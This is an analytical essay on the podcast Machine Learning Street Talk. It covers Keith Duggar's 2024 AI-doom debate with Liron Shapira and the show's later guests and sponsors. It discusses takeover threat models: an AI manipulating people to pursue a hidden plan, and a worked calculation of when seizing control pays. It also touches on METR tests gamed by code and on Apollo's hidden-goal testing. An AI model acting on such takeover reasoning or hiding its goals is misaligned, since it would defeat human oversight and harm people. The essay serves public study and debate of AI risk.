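Two of the claims Duggar defended are mathematical. A language model with a fixed context and no other memory is a finite automaton, and no finite automaton can check whether brackets match at every depth of nesting. The later proofs do not contradict either claim, because the models they describe achieve universal computation through access to more text or storage. No achievement by an AI system could refute these claims either.

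Evidence can test Duggar's use of the distinction to explain the limits of current models, as well as any forecast that those limits would keep such models from difficult original reasoning. Tao's assessment of o1 in September 2024 was consistent with such a forecast. But by the end of May 2026, an OpenAI model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Erdős had asked how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Shapira (2026), who links to the result in the notes to one of his episodes, discussed it in connection with a livestream on May 29 about what AI means for mathematicians.

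The disproof is consistent with the theorem about automata, which doesn't rule out a machine with a large finite memory finding it. A hundred-page proof fits in a megabyte. But the disproof is strong evidence against the idea that models were held back in 2024 by being finite automata, at least in mathematics. If the September episode is read as a prediction that language models would not produce original mathematics, the prediction was wrong.

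Duggar's argument can be partly defended. AI systems in 2026 often write very long chains of thought, run programs and save notes to files, which makes them closer to Schuurmans's model with a memory attached than to a language model alone. If those additions explain the systems' success on open problems, Duggar was right about what was missing, though it was easier to supply than his argument suggested. Giving the same model the same problems with and without the additions would test this.

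## Duggar's debate on AI doom and the show's guests since, October 2024 to 2026

Duggar and Shapira spent the first eleven minutes of their October 8, 2024 debate on Duggar's P(doom) before turning to Turing machines. Shapira titled the episode "Dr. Keith Duggar has a high P(doom)?!" and promised listeners that the estimate "might shock you," but the notes that Doom Debates published contain no figure. The title suggests a high number, and Shapira chose it after hearing Duggar's answer. The word "shock" could describe a high or a low estimate. That summer, in *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira had called Hanson's P(doom), which was below 1 percent, "shockingly different" from his own.

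Even a number would be hard to interpret without a time frame. A 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year would come to about 10 percent over a decade and 63 percent over a century. One chapter of the debate, nearly ten minutes long, is called "The 100-Year View," so Duggar may have had a long period in mind, but that is a guess. The notes also don't include his reasons for the estimate.

### Along the doom train

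Shapira structures his debates around what he calls the doom train, the chain of reasoning that concludes humanity is doomed. Doom Debates catalogues the stops where people get off, meaning their reasons for not accepting the next step. He and Duggar spent about an hour going through the stops. The episode's chapter list names them but doesn't include what either man said. Shapira gives some of his answers in other episodes, but the chapter list isn't enough to determine Duggar's.

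They started with the difference between intelligence and optimization power. In July 2024, replying to the investor Martin Casado, Shapira had described intelligence as hitting "tiny high-value targets in exponentially-large search spaces." A twenty-step plan with ten options at each step has 10^20 possible versions, and perhaps only a handful of them work. A system that reliably finds one that works is powerful, whether or not its method counts as reasoning. This may be why the argument about finite automata mattered much less to Shapira than to Duggar.

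They spent another six minutes on whether intelligence is sufficient to take over. One of Shapira's listeners had put the objection well in June, saying that an AI without a robot army depends on people as a football coach depends on players. Even a great coach who knows exactly what the team should do will lose if the players are chimpanzees or refuse to cooperate. The obvious reply is that people carry out strangers' plans for money every day, and an AI could earn or steal money. But the AI would then have to keep many people working on a long plan without any of them noticing its purpose. Intelligence helps with that too, though nobody knows how much.

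The next chapter, "The Hackable Universe and AI Threats," presumably concerned this uncertainty. If institutions and human minds have exploitable flaws as software does, a clever enough attacker will find them. But software is unusually easy to attack because an attacker can try thousands of variations on a private copy and then use the one that works. Nobody can rehearse manipulating a government this way, and a failed attempt may alert the victim.

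Duggar and Shapira spent two minutes on nuclear extinction and AI doom. Shapira takes the nuclear danger seriously, and later that month he spent half an hour attacking the investor Ben Horowitz for saying that nuclear proliferation is good. A nuclear war could kill billions of people and still leave survivors who rebuild. Unlike warheads, a hostile superintelligence might adapt to what the survivors do. But nuclear weapons exist and have nearly been used by mistake, while the case for AI doom depended on a machine that nobody had built.

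One alternative to building AGI is to build only narrow AI, systems that each do one kind of task. MLST later presented the best case for this in June 2026, when Scarfe interviewed John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins. According to Machine Learning Street Talk, AlphaFold predicts one experiment extraordinarily well but is not a model of the cell. Jumper said that on a given drug target it is "wrong nine times out of ten." Even so, it replaced work that used to take a year and about $100,000 per structure. Narrow systems can clearly do a great deal of good, but general systems are useful too, so every developer would have to refrain from building them. Shapira doubts that they would. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity* (2026), recorded at a conference that June, he answered "I claim humanity is generally insane" to an opponent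 who expected warnings about AGI to bring humanity to its senses.

### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Duggar and Shapira spent by far the most time on the orthogonality thesis, which treats intelligence and goals as independent. They introduced it together with instrumental convergence, then argued about orthogonality alone for nearly 24 minutes, longer than they had spent on the previous five topics combined. It was probably their main disagreement about doom. When Duggar and Scarfe interviewed Robert Miles in 2023, they covered the thesis and another subject in a total of two minutes.

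The usual argument for the thesis starts from a simple model of a planner. The planner has a world model, which gives the probability P(o|a) of each outcome o if it takes action a, and a utility function U(o), which scores the outcomes. It picks the action with the highest expected utility, the sum over all outcomes of P(o|a) × U(o). Because P doesn't depend on U, reversing the sign of U leaves the planner's knowledge of the world unchanged but makes it pursue the outcomes it used to avoid.

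One may object that a language model has no separate component for its goals. It learns its abilities and tendencies from the same text, so some combinations may be very unlikely to come out of training, even if a programmer could specify them. Another objection, from moral philosophy, is that if there are moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent mind might discover them and act on them. This assumes that the mind would also care that something is wrong, which is different from discovering that it is.

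The objection from training seems to me the stronger of the two, because orthogonality is only a claim about what is possible. To argue for doom, Shapira must also show that developers are likely to end up with a system with a dangerous goal. Part of his answer is what he calls edge instantiation, in which a system that optimizes hard for some measure delivers exactly what the measure captures and none of the good things people assumed would come with it. For example, a hospital that aimed only to shorten its waiting lists could do so by turning patients away.

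Someone can reject orthogonality and still have a high P(doom), because they might think that intelligent machines will tend to have decent goals but expect people to destroy themselves with obedient ones. So if Duggar rejected orthogonality, that would not contradict the episode's title.

Instrumental convergence applies to resources as well as survival. A machine meant to cure malaria and one meant to win at chess would both do better with more computers, but whether either has reason to seize them depends on the odds of success. Suppose a system already achieves a fraction v of its goal, would achieve all of it by taking control, and would achieve none of it if the attempt failed. The attempt is worth making when its chance of success exceeds v. That chance must be above 90 percent for a system that already achieves 90 percent of its goal, but only above 10 percent for one that achieves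 a tenth.

This weakens an argument that a guest named Rob made against Shapira in June 2024. Rob said that a superintelligent AI would never dare to attack humanity, because even a 99.9 percent chance of victory would not satisfy it. That is true only if the AI already has nearly everything it wants. The calculation does give some support to people who hope to keep AI systems cooperative by making sure the systems benefit from cooperating.

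Duggar and Shapira finished with Yudkowsky's "The Rocket Alignment Problem," a dialogue in which engineers want to reach the moon before anyone understands how to aim a rocket there. Yudkowsky argues that a rocket can miss without any ill will. This is a good answer to people who think the doom argument requires malevolent machines, though it assumes that AI must work properly the first time, as a moon landing must.

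### Critics and replies

Shapira remains the main documented critic of the show from the AI safety side, and Duggar's appearance is the clearest reply by either host. The exchange was courteous. Shapira called Duggar a great sport and thanked him for coming "into the lion's den" instead of ignoring or blocking him. He continued to respond to MLST interviews, beginning with Kambhampati's that November.

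The two podcasts also share some guests. In July 2024, Shapira criticized Mike Israetel, a sports scientist and fitness influencer, for not considering that alignment might be too hard to solve within five to twenty years. Israetel later debated on MLST whether AI can understand anything and what happens if machines become smarter than people.

### Fewer warnings, more measurement

The guests of 2025 and 2026 can be compared with the earlier count. Machine Learning Street Talk's episode list has 51 entries from early 2025 to May 31, 2026, and the show's own feed adds six more up to August 10. Episodes are categorized by the same rule as before, and a passing discussion of risk doesn't change the category.

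| Episode type | January 2023 to June 2024 | Early 2025 to August 10, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A guest warns of existential risk | 6 | 3 |
| A guest dismisses it, with nobody warning | 1 | 1 |
| AI's dangers or superintelligence are a subject, but the guest's position is different or unclear | 4 | 6 |
| Commentary, no guest named | 1 | 0 |
| Other subjects | 42 | 47 |
| Total | 54 | 57 |

The three warnings came from Connor Leahy and his colleague Gabriel Alfour, from a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo, Gary Marcus and Dan Hendrycks, and from Hendrycks alone. The dismissal came from Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, who argued against "slowing down out of fear." The group of six consists of Carson, Israetel, the statistician Michael I. Jordan, the security researcher Ilia Shumailov and the research groups METR and Apollo Research. Some of these classifications are judgment calls.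 For example, Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching organization fast.ai, discussed existential risk for seven minutes, but the episode is counted under other subjects because it was about coding.

Episodes warning about AI therefore became rarer, though they no longer depended so heavily on Leahy. None of the 34 episodes after Hendrycks's in August 2025 was a warning, unless METR's and Apollo's count.

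Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress toward superintelligence. In the debate, published on June 24, 2025, he defended short timelines by extrapolating from growth in computing power. Marcus replied that AI still had not solved problems of cognition that he had described in 2001. The notes describe an "explosive" debate in which Kokotajlo "predicts AGI by 2028," but the show's chapter list gives 2028 as his median, the date by which he thought AGI had an even chance of arriving. The notes therefore made him sound much surer than he was. This exaggeration favored alarm, unlike one in 2022, when the show overstated a skeptical result.

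Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, returned in August to discuss strategy. He argued against a secret American project to build superintelligence first. Rivals would spot its data centers by satellite and rush to start their own projects, and they could sabotage the American one through its training data or power supply. He called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and thought it already existed. He wanted governments to rely on it, to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states, and to compete at using AI rather than at reaching superintelligence. The analogy is weakest on detection, because everyone can see a missile launch, but rivals may disagree about when a data center has become a bid for world domination. A mistake could start the conflict that deterrence is meant to prevent.

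By 2026 the show had moved on to how to measure such dangers. In May, Beth Barnes and David Rein of METR came on to explain their best-known graph. It plots the release date of leading models against the length of task, in human working time, that they complete half the time. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, which means the length has grown exponentially. Barnes and Rein were careful about what follows from this, and METR had also found that human maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed the automatic tests. Barnes added that "overhyped now" and "big deal later" are not correlated claims. Duggar may hold both views, since he criticized claims about AI reasoning in 2024 and the title of his debate suggests a high P(doom).

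### The episodes with Duggar

Only four of the 51 entries name Duggar, but most of the descriptions are cut short, so he may have taken part in others. All six episodes from June 22 to August 10, 2026 name Scarfe as the interviewer. The full notes to the Kokotajlo and Hendrycks episodes credit no interviewer, so they are not evidence of how Duggar responds to warnings about AI.

Two of the four, both from July 2025, are with Kenneth Stanley and Akarsh Kumar, an MIT doctoral student. They had compared neural networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, Stanley's old experiment in which people bred images by selecting the ones they found interesting. The others learned to copy the finished image by gradient descent, the standard training method, which corrects a network's errors in many small steps. The pictures looked alike, but the Picbreeder network had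 a separate part for the skull's mouth, which could open and close, while in the trained network all the parts were tangled together.

Duggar compared this to two physics classes he took in high school. One had students memorize a formula for each situation, and the other used calculus to derive the formulas, which he found easier and more powerful. This complaint differs from the one about finite automata because it concerns how a system organizes what it has learned, which more memory would not fix. Oddly, the notes to the shorter of the two episodes list Duggar among the guests.

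Stanley's work also bears on the first stop of the doom train. He holds that the stepping stones to a great discovery rarely resemble the discovery, so a search that aims straight at an ambitious target tends to miss it. If that is right, a single-minded optimizer is weaker than Shapira's definition of intelligence implies. But this is little comfort about doom, because an AI could also explore without a fixed target, and it would then be harder to predict. After the interview, the hosts recorded their own conversation, which included a four-minute section titled "A Sober View on AI Risk." The title suggests some distance from the alarm, but it doesn't rule out a high P(doom).

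Both hosts also interviewed Karl Friston, a neuroscientist they describe as their hero, in an episode titled "Why Intelligence Can't Get Too Large." An upper limit on intelligence would make people safer only if the limit were close to the human level. Even then, a developer could run thousands of copies of a system at that limit.

The interview with Brad Carson on May 31, 2026 is the best evidence of how Duggar treats someone who wants AI restrained. Carson, a former congressman and general counsel of the US Army, runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Machine Learning Street Talk described the episode as roughly eighty minutes of Duggar "pushing back." Carson argued that "the genie is not out of the bottle" because the West still controls the chips that AI runs on. As a precedent, he said that biologists halted research on recombinant DNA at Asilomar in 1975. But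 biologists had paused some of the experiments the year before, and the Asilomar conference set the safety rules under which they resumed, so the precedent supports a pause followed by regulation better than a lasting ban.

According to the show, Duggar's pushback took the conversation to a darker subject, software that gives a person a score of 0.73 for being a combatant, after which a strike follows. If such scores are accurate on average, 270 of every 1,000 people who receive that score are not combatants. A commander can know and accept this in advance, yet nobody is held responsible for any particular death. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks also cannot explain why the model chose that person.

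After the recording, the show added a note saying it had learned that Carson's group "is backed by EA-aligned philanthropy." EA is effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk. Listeners may reasonably want to know who funds an advocacy group, but the funding has no bearing on whether Asilomar is a good precedent. The METR episode four weeks earlier has no such note, so this one is weak evidence that the show is suspicious of safety organizations in general.

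### Sponsors and members

YesPress reports that the show has had paid partnerships with PolyAI, a maker of voice assistants, and with NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. The notes to two episodes from March 2026 promote NVIDIA's GTC event. Although the show promises to remove the hype, both repeat the company's advertising copy, calling GTC "the premier AI conference" and offering listeners who register through the show's link a chance to win a computer. The chapter list for the Howard episode labels the promotion as a sponsor slot, but the description of the other episode, with Robert Lange of the research company Sakana AI, includes it without a label.

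Despite NVIDIA's funding, Howard's episode, "Vibe Coding is a Slot Machine", criticizes a popular use of the models that run on NVIDIA's chips. Similarly, Google advertised its Gemini models on the Kokotajlo debate, which was about the danger of the race between AI companies.

Access may have softened the show's tone more than advertising did. On August 5, 2025, between episodes carrying Gemini advertisements, MLST released a "World Exclusive" on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive worlds from text. The hosts had been invited to DeepMind's offices, but according to the episode notes, the episode was not sponsored. Scarfe called Genie 3 the most mind-blowing technology he had ever seen, and the notes describe it as "revolutionary" and "a monumental step." The notes also mention that it was a prototype, and one chapter covers its limitations, but the episode is still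 hype by any ordinary standard.

Six of the 51 entries have a sponsorship label in the title, three of them for Prolific, which supplies human data to AI developers. By summer 2026 the disclosures had become more detailed. Normal Computing, a chip company, paid the production and travel costs of an episode about its work, and MLST stated that the company had not seen the video before publication. Apollo Research had a similar arrangement for its episode on testing AI for hidden goals, and the disclosure stated that the show kept full editorial control. The notes to that episode also warn that some results came from an unfinished version of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. These statements rule out a sponsor's veto, but they don't show whether either sponsor would have been on the show without paying.

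YesPress reports that members can join calls with both Scarfe and Duggar, so Duggar is part of what they pay for, even though Scarfe conducts most of the recent interviews.
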